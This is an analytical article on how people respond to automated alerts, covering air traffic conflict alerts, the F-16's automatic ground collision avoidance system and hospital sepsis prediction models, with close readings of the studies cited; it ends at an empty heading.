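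Most of these experiments are also limited by how common they made real dangers. Roughly half the events were real in the studies by Dixon, by Wiczorek and by Wickens and Colcombe, so even their worst alarms were true more often than not. Real dangers are much rarer outside experiments, and air traffic controllers have had to work with alerts that were nearly always false.

### Conflict alerts in real traffic

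Air traffic control systems issue conflict alerts when two aircraft are about to come closer than the rules allow. According to *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007), the system projects each aircraft's course for a set time ahead, such as 75 seconds, and calculates the distance between the aircraft at each point. If the distance drops below the required minimum, the aircraft's labels on the radar display change, and in some control rooms a sound also plays.

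The system has no information about what pilots are about to do, so it may give an alert when two aircraft are heading towards each other even if one will turn away in 12 seconds, as its flight plan requires. Predicting less far ahead would avoid many of these false alerts, but would leave less time to prevent a real conflict. In that time, the controller must notice the alert, read the altitudes, choose an instruction and give it to the pilot, who must then turn the aircraft.

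The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had reason to worry that controllers were ignoring warnings. In 2006 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, cited 11 investigations in which controllers had missed a conflict or low-altitude alert or had not acted properly on it. The NTSB asked the FAA to redesign both alert systems.

Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, examined radar records of 495 conflict alerts for a cry-wolf effect, in which false alerts teach controllers to ignore warnings. Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, with the share ranging from 28% to 58% across control centres. If there were a cry-wolf effect, controllers at centres with a higher share of false alerts should have missed more of the true ones or responded to them later.

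Air traffic control centres with more false alerts also had more alerts that received no response, but there was no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true ones. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, an earlier version of the analysis, covered 497 alerts from five facilities and also found no link between false alerts and aircraft coming too close. This pattern is very different from probability matching, which would have led controllers to ignore a large share of both true and false alerts.

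The most likely reason is that controllers could check alerts against the traffic they constantly watch on radar. They had often ordered a change of course before the alert went off. The students given the deliberately awkward gauge could also check alerts, but this took effort, and they had to steer with a joystick at the same time. FAA rules also require controllers to "evaluate the reason for the alert without delay", and ignoring a true alert could kill hundreds of people.

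One finding by Wickens and colleagues supports this explanation. When it was hard to picture whether two aircraft's flight paths would meet, and so hard to check the alert, controllers relied more on it to tell them about a conflict but complied less with its warnings. Wickens and colleagues saw no need for substantial changes to the alert algorithms in general, but suggested modifying the system to help with conflicts of this kind.

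The study can't rule out a cry-wolf effect altogether. Even at the centre with the lowest rate, 28% of alerts were false, so controllers who hardly ever saw a false alert might have responded faster than any in the records. A comparison across so few centres could also easily miss a small effect, or one that appears only when a controller is overloaded.

### Alerts that are true but useless

The FAA's analysis found that a much higher share of alerts were of no use to controllers. Allendoerfer and colleagues matched 607 conflict alerts and 178 low-altitude warnings with recordings of what controllers said on the radio. The alerts came from five centres that handle aircraft between airports and 17 facilities that handle them near airports.

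Controllers gave no response to 62% of the conflict alerts between airports and 44% of those near airports. None of these cases led to an operational error, the FAA's term for letting aircraft come too close. In 67% of the cases where controllers did respond, they had acted before the alert went off. Between airports, 31% of alerts lasted no more than 12 seconds, which is less time than a controller and pilot need to respond.

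Allendoerfer and colleagues estimate from these figures that between 81% and 87% of conflict alerts were nuisances or unnecessary. The higher figure is the 62% of alerts that received no response plus the two-thirds of the remaining 38% in which the controller had already acted. The lower figure comes from the same calculation using the 44% no-response rate near airports.

This is consistent with the 45% that Wickens and colleagues found, because a nuisance alert can be correct. An alert may go off when two aircraft really are on course to come too close, but the controller has already told one of them to turn. Other alerts concern military aircraft flying in formation, or training flights whose manoeuvres the controllers have agreed in advance. These alerts still interrupt controllers, even when the system has applied its rules correctly.

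The estimate of nuisance alerts depends on how one interprets a lack of response over the radio. Allendoerfer and colleagues count an alert as a nuisance if nobody responded and nothing went wrong, but the alert might have usefully prompted a controller to look again before deciding that no action was necessary. Delays are also ambiguous. When the first response to a conflict came after the alert, controllers typically took 78 seconds to advise the pilot of nearby traffic and 88 seconds to give an instruction. Allendoerfer and colleagues think that controllers were waiting to see how the situation developed, though in a laboratory the same delays might look like a cry-wolf effect.

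They warn that so many nuisance alerts may desensitise controllers, but they base this on research in other fields and acknowledge that their own records don't show it. They also cite a finding that people do better without an aid that is less than 70% reliable, and apply it to alerts of which more than 80% were unnecessary. The 80% figure counts only alerts, whereas reliability in laboratory studies usually means the share of all cases that the aid gets right, including those where it correctly gives no alert. A conflict alert system correctly gives no alert for nearly every pair of aircraft, so by that measure it is far more than 70% reliable.

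### When nearly every alert is false

In *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, Diack, Blundell and Li (2024) studied how controllers in West Africa cope with alerts that are almost always false. They examined all 315 short-term conflict alerts that one control system produced between January and November 2023. Three experienced controllers reviewed the alerts and found that 313 (99.4%) were false.

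Most of the false alerts involved one aircraft or none. The system combined radar with position signals broadcast by aircraft, and it often failed to match them up. In 229 cases it treated one aircraft as two in the same place at the same height. In another 29 cases it compared two false positions, with no aircraft involved. Only 57 alerts concerned two aircraft, and 55 of those pairs were far enough apart.

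Diack and colleagues attribute these 55 partly to the controllers, who sometimes closed an aircraft's electronic record just before the aircraft left their airspace, probably to have fewer flights to manage. The system could then raise an alert about that aircraft and another arriving 1,000 feet below it. The controllers knew that this caused false alerts.

In Diack and colleagues' survey of 26 controllers, 73% said the false alerts increased their workload, and 38% said they reduced their awareness of the traffic. While 27% said they usually suppressed alerts because there were so many, 73% said they still examined an alert before acknowledging it. If their answers are accurate, most of them kept checking alerts even though only about 1 in 160 was true. Alerts came only about once a day, and checking one was quick, whereas ignoring a true one could lead to a collision.

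No incident resulted from any of the alerts. Diack and colleagues suggest that controllers were anticipating conflicts using other tools, including one that compares flight plans and gives earlier, more accurate warnings. Only two alerts in 11 months were true, which is too few to show whether controllers had become slower to answer a real one. The survey does show that some controllers had stopped examining the alerts, as Breznitz's hypothesis predicts.

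In January 2025, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington after a true alert did not lead to action. All 67 people aboard died, according to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River*. AeroXplorer's *100% Preventable* reports that a conflict warning appeared on the controller's radar display while the aircraft were still 1.6 miles apart, but the controller, who had 12 aircraft to handle within two minutes, did not issue a safety alert. The NTSB blamed excessive dependence on visual separation, in which pilots avoid other aircraft by looking out for them. Its recommendations include changes to conflict alert systems, according to AVweb.

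Allendoerfer and colleagues list visual separation as one cause of nuisance alerts, because the system can't tell when pilots are keeping apart by eye. An airport that uses visual separation heavily may therefore have many conflict alerts that require no action. A cry-wolf effect could develop there, especially in a busy controller with little time to check, but the accident alone doesn't show that one did.

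### What controllers could change

In the 1990s, accident investigators found that someone at an FAA facility had muffled the loudspeaker for low-altitude warnings with paper and masking tape. Controllers also have official ways to silence alerts. They can suppress a single alert by keyboard or trackball, and a facility can switch off alerts in a particular area, such as a military training zone.

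Allendoerfer and colleagues write that controllers often have little reason to suppress an alert. The alert may end before they finish entering the command, and a suppressed alert may not return when the danger grows. Controllers and their supervisors also worry about being blamed if an accident follows. In 2000 the NTSB asked the FAA to shrink the areas without low-altitude warnings, since a missed warning can be fatal. Allendoerfer and colleagues argue that leaving nuisance alerts on may be the greater risk, because these alerts distract controllers and make them trust the system less.

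They propose a snooze function as a compromise. A controller could suppress an alert, but it would come back if the conflict had not cleared after 20 seconds, for example, or if the aircraft were projected to come too close within 45 seconds instead of 75. Alerts that were already most urgent could not be suppressed. They also recommend that facilities look for places where controllers often suppress alerts by hand, and correct the settings there. They expect that making alerts louder without reducing nuisance alerts would only irritate controllers and lower their trust further.

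In one recording, a pilot asked why he kept getting low-altitude alerts when he followed the published approach to the runway. The controller explained that the system had the wrong safe altitudes for the area, and that during a normal descent "the thing starts going bananas". The controller had to pass on each warning anyway, and did not know whether anyone would fix the settings.

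## The F-16 system that takes control to avoid the ground

When an F-16 fighter is about to hit the ground, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) takes over the controls, pulls the aircraft up and then returns control to the pilot. It acts without waiting for the pilot to decide, whereas air traffic controllers can check a conflict alert and choose to do nothing. Pilots fiercely resisted the system during its long development, according to ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a presentation for air safety investigators. The US Air Force introduced it in 2014, and within a few years the F-16 pilots whom researchers questioned trusted it highly.

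### Why warnings were not enough

The system is meant to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. The pilot may be too busy to notice the danger, have lost track of which way is up, or have passed out during a hard turn. Such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024).

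Engineers first tried warnings. Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, credit ground warning systems with preventing many crashes but describe three weaknesses. The systems gave so many unnecessary warnings that pilots turned them off. They could not help a pilot who was unconscious or disoriented, and even an alert pilot could misread a warning or respond with the wrong manoeuvre. In 2005 and 2006, a US Defense Department safety body reviewed crashes of fighter and attack aircraft and found that the rate of flights into terrain had not changed, although the services had added numerous warning systems.

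### Waiting until the pilot would have acted

Auto-GCAS locates the aircraft on a stored digital terrain map and compares its projected flight path with the height of the ground ahead. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft until the wings are level and pulls up at 5 g, or five times the force of gravity. Pilots learn the same manoeuvre in training.

The designers ranked their aims in this order:

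1. Do no harm. The system must not make flying more dangerous. For example, FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction* explains that it disables itself if it can't confirm which way up the aircraft is, because it might otherwise pull the aircraft into the ground.
2. Do not impede. The system must not interfere with the pilot's mission.
3. Avoid the collision.

Preventing crashes was the lowest of the design priorities, so the designers were willing to let the system miss some crashes if preventing them would mean endangering or obstructing pilots on other flights. They still expected it to prevent up to 98% of crashes like those in the historical record.

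To meet the second aim, they had to find out when pilots would consider a recovery too early. Earlier projects had used height above the ground, which is a poor guide. A fighter flying level at 500 feet over a plain may be safe, while one in a steep dive at 5,000 feet may have only a few seconds left. In flight tests that began in 1997, pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than intended.

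Pilots considered a recovery premature if it began more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which the hardest practical pull-up would still clear the ground. The engineers called this 1.5-second interval the nuisance budget.

A warning can't meet this standard. Earlier research had shown that even a pilot who is fully aware of the situation needs at least 2 seconds to begin the right recovery, so the warning must come at least 2 seconds before the last moment to recover. That is at least half a second before pilots think a recovery is due. An automatic recovery needs no reaction time and can begin within the 1.5 seconds.

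Niedober and colleagues conclude that no warning system can avoid nuisance warnings entirely. That probably goes too far, since the tests measured when pilots would pull up, and a pilot may not mind hearing a warning half a second earlier. The argument for automatic recovery doesn't depend on this point, though, because no warning helps an unconscious pilot.

The 1.5 seconds must also cover any inaccuracy in the map, the sensors and the prediction of how the aircraft will pull up. With worse data, the engineers would have had to either start recoveries earlier, which would have annoyed pilots, or accept more crashes. The system's first version, in the 1980s, had no terrain map and used a radar altimeter to measure height above the ground. By the end of the main test programme in 2010, Auto-GCAS had made 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command,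 which runs the Air Force's fighter squadrons.

### What the test pilots said

Nhut Ho, an engineer at California State University, Northridge, led a study of trust in the system from 2012 to 2014, before squadrons received it. In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, Koltai, Ho and colleagues report questionnaire and interview responses from 15 experimental test pilots, all of whom had flown with Auto-GCAS at least once.

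*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015), which draws on the same interviews, reports that the strongest influence on pilots' trust was that the system avoided unneeded activations. Pilots said it never pulled up sooner than they would have. They also valued its reliability in tests and its use of a familiar manoeuvre.

Eleven pilots marked on a graph how capable they thought the system was and how much they trusted it, at first and after gaining experience. Most initially trusted it less than they thought its capability warranted, and with experience this gap shrank until it was slight. Because the pilots supplied both ratings, the graph shows only that they considered their trust about right, not whether it was calibrated to the system's actual capability.

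Nearly two-thirds of the pilots were comfortable with a system that does the whole job and then tells the person what it did. Those with the least experience of Auto-GCAS accepted the least automation. Several pilots said it would help their colleagues without mentioning that it might help them, and a pilot who thinks only others need the system has little reason to leave it on. Some people in the Air Force also believed that crashes into the ground weeded out weak pilots.

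Koltai and colleagues acknowledge that people who helped develop and test the system may have viewed it too favourably. Pilots in ordinary squadrons had no part in that work.

### Three years in the squadrons

Joseph Lyons, a psychologist at the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), worked with Ho and others to question F-16 pilots in three yearly rounds between 2015 and 2018. Lyons (2021), in *Trust Research in AFRL*, summarises the results:

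| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots surveyed | 142 | 100 | 77 |
| Pilots interviewed | 168 | 131 | 103 |
| Trust in the system | Highly variable, moderate at best | Moderate to high | Very high |
| Pilots who had experienced an activation | about 10% | about 20% | about 34% |

In the first year, pilots knew little about the system, and early errors made them uncertain about it. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler et al., 2017) nevertheless concluded from that year's interviews that pilots generally trusted the system appropriately. Their uncertainty is consistent with this conclusion, because moderate trust is reasonable when a system is new and still has faults.

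Pilots also tended to blame the faults on hardware, which may have protected their trust in the system's decisions. A pilot who knows that a sensor failed has no reason to think that the system misjudges terrain. The students in Jieun Lee's milk plant could not separate hardware faults from bad decisions.

Unneeded activations continued. In the second year, pilots were increasingly worried about a new kind, and by the third year engineers were preparing a fix. Trust still kept rising, which Lyons attributes partly to pilots understanding the problem and being able to predict it and do something about it. He does not report what share of activations were unneeded, which prevents a direct comparison with the alarms in laboratory experiments. In Giardina's Air Force article, *711 HPW researches Human-Machine Trust*, Lyons says only that the system "does not interfere very often".

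### Arrows that show a recovery coming

Auto-GCAS gives pilots one visible sign of what it is about to do. When it detects a possible collision, two arrowheads, called chevrons, appear at the left and right of the display in front of the pilot. They move towards each other as the danger grows, and when they meet, Auto-GCAS pulls the aircraft up. This gives the pilot a chance to pull up first and avoid the automatic recovery.

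Some test pilots liked that the chevrons let them anticipate the system, while others feared that pilots would use the chevrons to judge how close to the ground they could fly. Pilots who tested the system during development typically wanted the chevrons off by default, while those who tested its use in operations wanted them on. Three of the 15 pilots said that Auto-GCAS would change how pilots fly, and one said that he was already more comfortable flying lower because of it. Such a change would be misuse, because the designers assumed that pilots would fly as they had before.

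Squadron pilots liked the chevrons from the first year and said they made the system predictable. By the third year, pilots were using them in training and operations for strafing, in which a pilot dives towards a ground target and fires the aircraft's gun. The chevrons had become part of how pilots flew near the ground, as some test pilots had feared. Lyons doesn't report whether pilots flew lower or took more risks as a result. Koltai and colleagues had proposed testing this in a simulator by showing the chevrons to only some pilots and comparing how low each group flew.

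### How news of saves affected trust

Two-thirds of the pilots in the third year had never experienced an activation, so they could not have learned to trust Auto-GCAS by watching it work, which is how the milk plant's operators learned about their pump. Much of the pilots' evidence came from reports of pilots it had saved.

The best known was a foreign student training with the Arizona Air National Guard in May 2016. He lost consciousness in a hard turn, and his F-16 dived towards the ground. His instructor told him to pull up, but he could not respond. The system began its recovery at 8,760 feet, with the aircraft travelling at 652 knots (about 750 miles per hour), according to the military aviation site Fighter Sweep. At that speed, an F-16 covers about 1,650 feet in 1.5 seconds. The episode lasted less than 30 seconds.

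The Air Force declassified the cockpit video that year. AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot* says the video clearly shows what would almost certainly have happened without the system. Lyons calls this save and its video the "tipping point" for trust in the second year, and says a later save of a student and an instructor "sealed the deal".

The video probably persuaded pilots because they could judge the case for themselves. They knew what such a dive meant and could see that the student was not flying the aircraft. A reliability figure of 98% better indicates how often the system should work, but it doesn't let pilots judge a case themselves. News of saves can also mislead, because it shows that a system can work, but not how often it fails. Earlier rumours had instead reduced trust. Koltai and colleagues heard gossip that Auto-GCAS didn't work, even though none of the aircraft that had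 crashed carried it.

Lyons's judgement that the video was decisive rests on what pilots said in interviews. Over the same years, pilots also learned more about the system, and it became part of their training. Instructors had them practise with a related function that lets a pilot order an automatic recovery, so more of them knew what one felt like. The researchers had no comparison group, such as squadrons that had the system but had not seen the video, so they could not separate the video's effect from that of the other changes. The number of pilots surveyed also fell by almost half, and those who still answered in the third year may have been keener on the system than those who did not.

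AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated page, credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, the laboratory's highest published count. Counting a save requires judging that the pilot would not have recovered in time, which is easy with an unconscious student but harder with a pilot who was awake. The count also doesn't measure how far the crash rate has fallen, since it leaves out crashes that the system failed to prevent.

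### Turning it off

Pilots can override a recovery, as Defence Blog notes, and they can switch Auto-GCAS off. In the first year of the squadron study, some units flew with it off, and some turned it off for formation flights. Individual pilots did not always make that choice, because units had their own policies. The Air Force had also decided to install the system and trained pilots to use it.

This makes it hard to tell how much trust contributed to use. A pilot who distrusts Auto-GCAS may leave it on because the squadron requires it. Leaving it on is also little trouble, since it does nothing on most flights. Pilots had to attend to the earlier warnings again and again, which gave them a reason to turn the warnings off even if they believed the warnings might one day save them.

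The test pilots' views suggest that people care less about control when a system takes it only when they would have acted anyway. But no study compared F-16 pilots who could override the system with pilots who could not, so the effect of the override is unknown. AFRL moved the technology to the F-35 in 2019, and the US Navy will begin fitting it to two more types of aircraft, according to Aviation Week. This wider adoption is little evidence of how the override affects pilots, because armed services choose the system for them.

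## Sepsis alerts in hospitals: one system ignored, one answered

Unlike Auto-GCAS, which acts on its own, a hospital alert helps a patient only if a doctor or nurse responds. Many US hospitals use software that searches patients' records for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Staff at one health system acknowledged 13% of alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model in 2023. At five hospitals that used a system from Johns Hopkins University, clinicians evaluated 89% of alerts, although they agreed with fewer than half of those.

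### Why hours matter

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. About 1.7 million US adults develop it each year and about 270,000 of them die, according to Scientific American. Doctors treat it with antibiotics and fluids, but its early signs, such as fever and a fast heartbeat, also occur in many other illnesses. "We still miss a lot of patients with sepsis," says Tom Valley, an intensive care doctor, in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*.

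*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) links each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. Hijjawi and Ssentongo (2026), in *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees*, put the increase at about 8%. Researchers mostly get such figures by comparing patients treated sooner with those treated later, and the two groups may also differ in how ill they were, so the effect of an hour's delay is uncertain. But treating every suspected case means giving antibiotics to people who don't need them.

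### Alarm fatigue

Hospital staff already had to attend to bedside monitors, drug pumps and computer messages. Alarm fatigue is the exhaustion and inattention caused by too many alarms, and clinicians often call it alert fatigue when the alarms are messages on a screen. It overlaps with the cry-wolf effect but can also affect staff who believe the alerts, since a nurse may think an alert is probably right and still have no time for it.

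Andrew Wong, who led a study of Epic's model, told MedCity News (2021) that alert fatigue also "dilutes the importance of other alerts in the system". In the milk plant, distrust of the pump did not spread to independent equipment, but attention given to one system's alerts is not available for another's.

Older sepsis alerts followed fixed rules. At one Johns Hopkins hospital, an alert appeared whenever a patient met two criteria for inflammation and one for organ dysfunction. A doctor there, interviewed for *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022), called it "irritating". It kept prompting for the same blood test, even after the doctor had recorded that the patient did not have sepsis.

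Hijjawi and Ssentongo surveyed trainee doctors at a Pennsylvania hospital in March 2022 about a similar rule-based alert, made by neither Epic nor Johns Hopkins. Of the 80 who knew the alert, 50 (62.5%) complained that it went off so often it caused fatigue. Among the 67 who found the alert or its companion treatment guide unhelpful, 50 said the alert flagged patients who clearly did not have sepsis, and 46 said it flagged patients already in treatment. Nearly all of the 67 agreed with a plan to switch the alert off temporarily. Only 92 of the hospital's 673 trainees answered the survey, and those most annoyed by the alert may have been the most likely to reply.

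### What outside tests of Epic's model found

Epic Systems makes electronic medical records that cover 54% of US patients, according to its chief executive. Its sepsis model uses a patient's record to calculate a risk score from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes. Each hospital sets the score that triggers an alert, and Epic suggests a value between 5 and 8.

Researchers often judge such models by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1. The AUROC does not depend on how rare sepsis is, so a model with a high AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms.

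Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. In 2021, Wong and his colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUROC of 0.63, according to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. At an alert threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%) and caught 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. About 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight of them to find one case.

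Many of those alerts were correct but useless, like the air traffic alerts that came after a controller had already acted. Doctors had been slow to give antibiotics to only 183 of the 843 patients. Staff therefore had to deal with about 38 flagged patients for each one whose treatment was late.

Epic replied that every health system must choose thresholds that balance missed cases against false alarms for each type of user, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but the model already missed two-thirds of cases at a threshold of 6. The hospital's managers set the threshold, so a nurse who gets too many alerts can't change it.

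At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, the number of alerts from the model jumped at 24 hospitals even though they had fewer patients, Piatek reports in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. The University of Michigan turned the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many, EHRIntelligence reports.

### How much the model learned from doctors' suspicions

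In *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, Mirugwe (2026) reports AUROC values for Epic's model of 87% overall, 63% with data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% with data from before they ordered a blood culture, which tests for bacteria in the blood. He describes these values as the percentage of cases in which the model identified high-risk patients, but AUROC does not measure the share of patients caught.

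Mirugwe credits all three figures to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024). That paper reported 0.87, 0.62 and 0.53, and the 0.63 comes from the 2021 study. The 0.62 also has a different meaning, because it covers predictions made before a patient met the formal criteria for sepsis, and doctors often suspect sepsis before then.

Kamran and colleagues examined 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They used the same alert threshold of 6.

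| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before a blood culture order | 0.53 | – | 6% |
| Before any order suggesting sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The orders in the last row are for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a test for lactate, which rises in severe sepsis. In 85% of sepsis cases, doctors had placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the formal criteria. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics. Epic's model uses antibiotics as an input, so its score may rise and trigger an alert at one o'clock. If the patient meets the criteria at two, the prediction counts as correct, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis an hour before the alert.

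The alerts in the last row told staff almost nothing, since 5% of them were true and 4.9% of all patients developed sepsis.

Part of the fall in accuracy reflects how little the record contained early in a stay. To estimate this effect, Kamran and colleagues built a simpler model that used vital signs, nurses' scores, demographic data and past visits, but not doctors' orders. It scored 0.60 before patients met the sepsis criteria, almost as high as Epic's 0.62. When only predictions made before any order suggesting sepsis were counted, its score fell to 0.51 and Epic's to 0.47. Epic's model lost more accuracy, as one would expect if it depended on the orders, but neither model could find sepsis before doctors suspected it.

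The method may also make the models look somewhat worse than they were. Kamran and colleagues used each patient's highest score from the period they were examining. Half of the sepsis patients met the criteria within 5 hours of admission, whereas patients without sepsis typically stayed for 86 hours and so had far more chances to receive a high score. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) notes that many studies score patients this way. It also gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for outside tests of Epic's first model, which shows how much results depend on the hospital and the method.

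### The hospitals that acknowledged 13% of alerts

Mirugwe attributes the 13% figure to *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024), but that article compares scores that predict general deterioration in patients, not sepsis alerts. The figure seems to come from a talk by Jennifer Johnson, a nurse practitioner at Yale New Haven Health. She said that Epic's sepsis model had fired more than 140,000 times there in the first ten months of 2023, or over 450 times a day, and that staff had acknowledged 13% of the alerts.

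AgileMD's *Sepsis Alliance Webinar Recap* (2024) summarises the talk. AgileMD sells eCART, the deterioration warning system that Yale New Haven adopted, and Edelson co-founded the company, so it has an interest in making Epic's model look bad. Staff may also have read many alerts without acknowledging them, for example because the patient was already on antibiotics.

Johnson reported that nurses completed a sepsis check, recorded how worried they were, or did both for more than 90% of patients with high eCART scores. Most of those scores were probably false alarms too. When Edelson and colleagues tested eCART on past records from the same hospitals, only 17% of its moderate-risk scores and 23% of its high-risk scores were followed within 24 hours by a death or a transfer to intensive care.

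The difference seems to be the number of alerts and what followed them. eCART flags at most 20 to 30 patients at a time, even in the largest hospital, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How Yale New Haven Health uses eCART to support clinicians and patients*. Each high score starts a set list of steps, and managers track whether staff complete them, so the 90% may reflect supervision as much as trust.

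### TREWS: most alerts rejected, nearly all answered

The Johns Hopkins system is called the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, or TREWS. Its developers trained it on past records from three hospitals, then set a separate threshold for each hospital to catch 80% of sepsis cases. Between April 2018 and March 2020, it screened patients at five hospitals in and around Maryland and Washington.

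| | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital visits screened | 469,419 | |
| Sepsis cases, identified afterwards from records | 9,805 | 2.1% of visits |
| Sepsis cases that TREWS flagged | 8,033 | 82% of sepsis cases |
| All visits with an alert | 31,591 | 6.7% of visits |
| Alerts that a clinician evaluated | 28,243 | 89% of alerts |
| Evaluated alerts that the clinician confirmed | 10,644 | 38% of evaluated alerts |

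Clinicians evaluated 73% of alerts within three hours, although only about 25% of the alerts were true by the criteria applied afterwards. Evaluating an alert means checking whether there is a problem, so it is not compliance in Meyer's sense, which means acting as if there is one. Most of these clinicians, like the air traffic controllers in West Africa, checked alerts they expected to reject.

Clinicians did not always judge the alerts correctly. They confirmed 71% of the alerts they evaluated for patients with sepsis. About half of all the alerts they confirmed were for patients who did not have sepsis by the criteria applied later. Some of those patients may have had it anyway, since doctors disagree about how to define sepsis. Others may have received antibiotics they did not need, which would be misuse, but the TREWS researchers could not measure overprescription.

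The TREWS team compares its 82% with the 33% of cases that Epic's model caught in the 2021 study. This exaggerates the difference in accuracy, because the 82% includes patients whom doctors had already begun to treat. Epic's model caught 79% in the study by Kamran and colleagues when cases were counted in a similar way, up to discharge. A larger share of TREWS alerts were still correct (25% against 16%), though the hospitals and the definitions of sepsis differed.

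### Why clinicians kept answering

Henry and colleagues interviewed 13 doctors and 7 nurses at one of the five hospitals, who had all used TREWS for at least six months. The interviews suggest several reasons for the high response rate, most of which have little to do with the quality of the predictions.

TREWS showed each alert as an icon in the clinician's list of patients, so it did not interrupt her and she could open it when she was ready. She could then confirm that the patient had sepsis, dismiss the alert, or pause it until she knew more. Doctors called the system a "second pair of eyes". They said they did not see it as a threat because they kept responsibility for the diagnosis and followed their own judgement when they disagreed with it.

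An option to record disagreement only helps if people know what it does. Doctors using the alert in the Pennsylvania survey could also silence it for a time by documenting why they thought a patient did not have sepsis. But 45% of the trainees who were familiar with the alert didn't know they could suppress it. The menu had no option for a patient already in treatment, and about a third of those who found the tools unhelpful asked for one.

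Clinicians could also check a TREWS alert at the bedside. After early feedback from staff, the developers made the system wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting anyone, giving up some warning time so that doctors could see a reason for the alert. This fits the earlier finding that people keep responding to doubtful alarms when checking is easy. Waiting for this sign also limits the system, because the patients who might gain most from early treatment are those whose sepsis isn't visible yet.

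The page behind each alert listed the patient's measurements and starred those that had most influenced the score. These reasons seem to have mattered less than one might expect. Many clinicians misunderstood how TREWS worked, and some thought it checked fixed thresholds as the old alert had. Clinicians did not think understanding its logic in a particular case would change their decision, and they rarely had time to use its more advanced features. The list may still have helped by showing them which measurements to check, even if it did not explain the prediction.

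Clinicians came to trust TREWS mostly by watching it handle different patients, hearing colleagues or department heads recommend it, and reading about how the developers had tested it. Before the launch, the team recruited respected local clinicians as champions. It also attended staff meetings and added a button for questions. Users could ask for changes to the interface and the sensitivity of the alerts. One user said it mattered to know the designers' motives because "when I apply that tool, I'm applying the judgment of the creators".

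Records from the five hospitals support some of this. Clinicians in emergency departments were 22% more likely to evaluate an alert within three hours, as were those who had recently answered another TREWS alert. Familiarity may explain the result for recent users, but people who like a system will also answer it repeatedly. Clinicians were less likely to evaluate an alert on time when their unit had received many in the previous 24 hours, so alarm fatigue affected TREWS too. They also wrongly dismissed more alerts in the evening and at night.

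The interviews can't show which feature mattered most, since the hospital introduced them together. The people who agreed to an interview may have liked TREWS more than those who did not, and the interviewers were research assistants familiar with the system. Hospitals also had a reason to encourage responses to the alerts, because the US government measures how promptly they treat sepsis. During the rollout, the technical and clinical teams received weekly emails on how staff were using the alerts.

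### Did answering the alerts help patients?

Among sepsis patients who had no antibiotic order when the TREWS alert appeared, those whose doctors confirmed the alert within three hours got their first order 1.85 hours sooner than those whose doctors dismissed it or did not evaluate it in time. Patients were not randomly assigned to have their alerts confirmed, so Scientific American overstates the evidence when it reports that TREWS sped up treatment by nearly two hours and cut in-hospital sepsis deaths by 18%.

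A doctor who confirms an alert thinks the patient has sepsis, so she orders antibiotics sooner than a doctor who thinks otherwise, and she might have done so without TREWS. When doctors dismissed an alert, the patient also more often lacked typical symptoms or had a complicated illness, and both can delay treatment. The researchers adjusted for such differences as far as the records allowed.

A better comparison includes every patient whose alert a doctor evaluated within three hours, whatever the doctor decided. These patients got antibiotics 1.12 hours sooner than the rest, but doctors who answer alerts promptly may also be less busy or work faster in general.

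Some of the researchers also stood to gain from a good result. Suchi Saria, who led the work, founded Bayesian Health, which licenses the technology from Johns Hopkins. She, Katharine Henry and the university are entitled to a share of the revenue, and the university owns part of the company. These interests are a reason to test the benefit independently, but they cast less doubt on the number of alerts clinicians answered, which the software recorded automatically.

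### Newer models and a randomised trial

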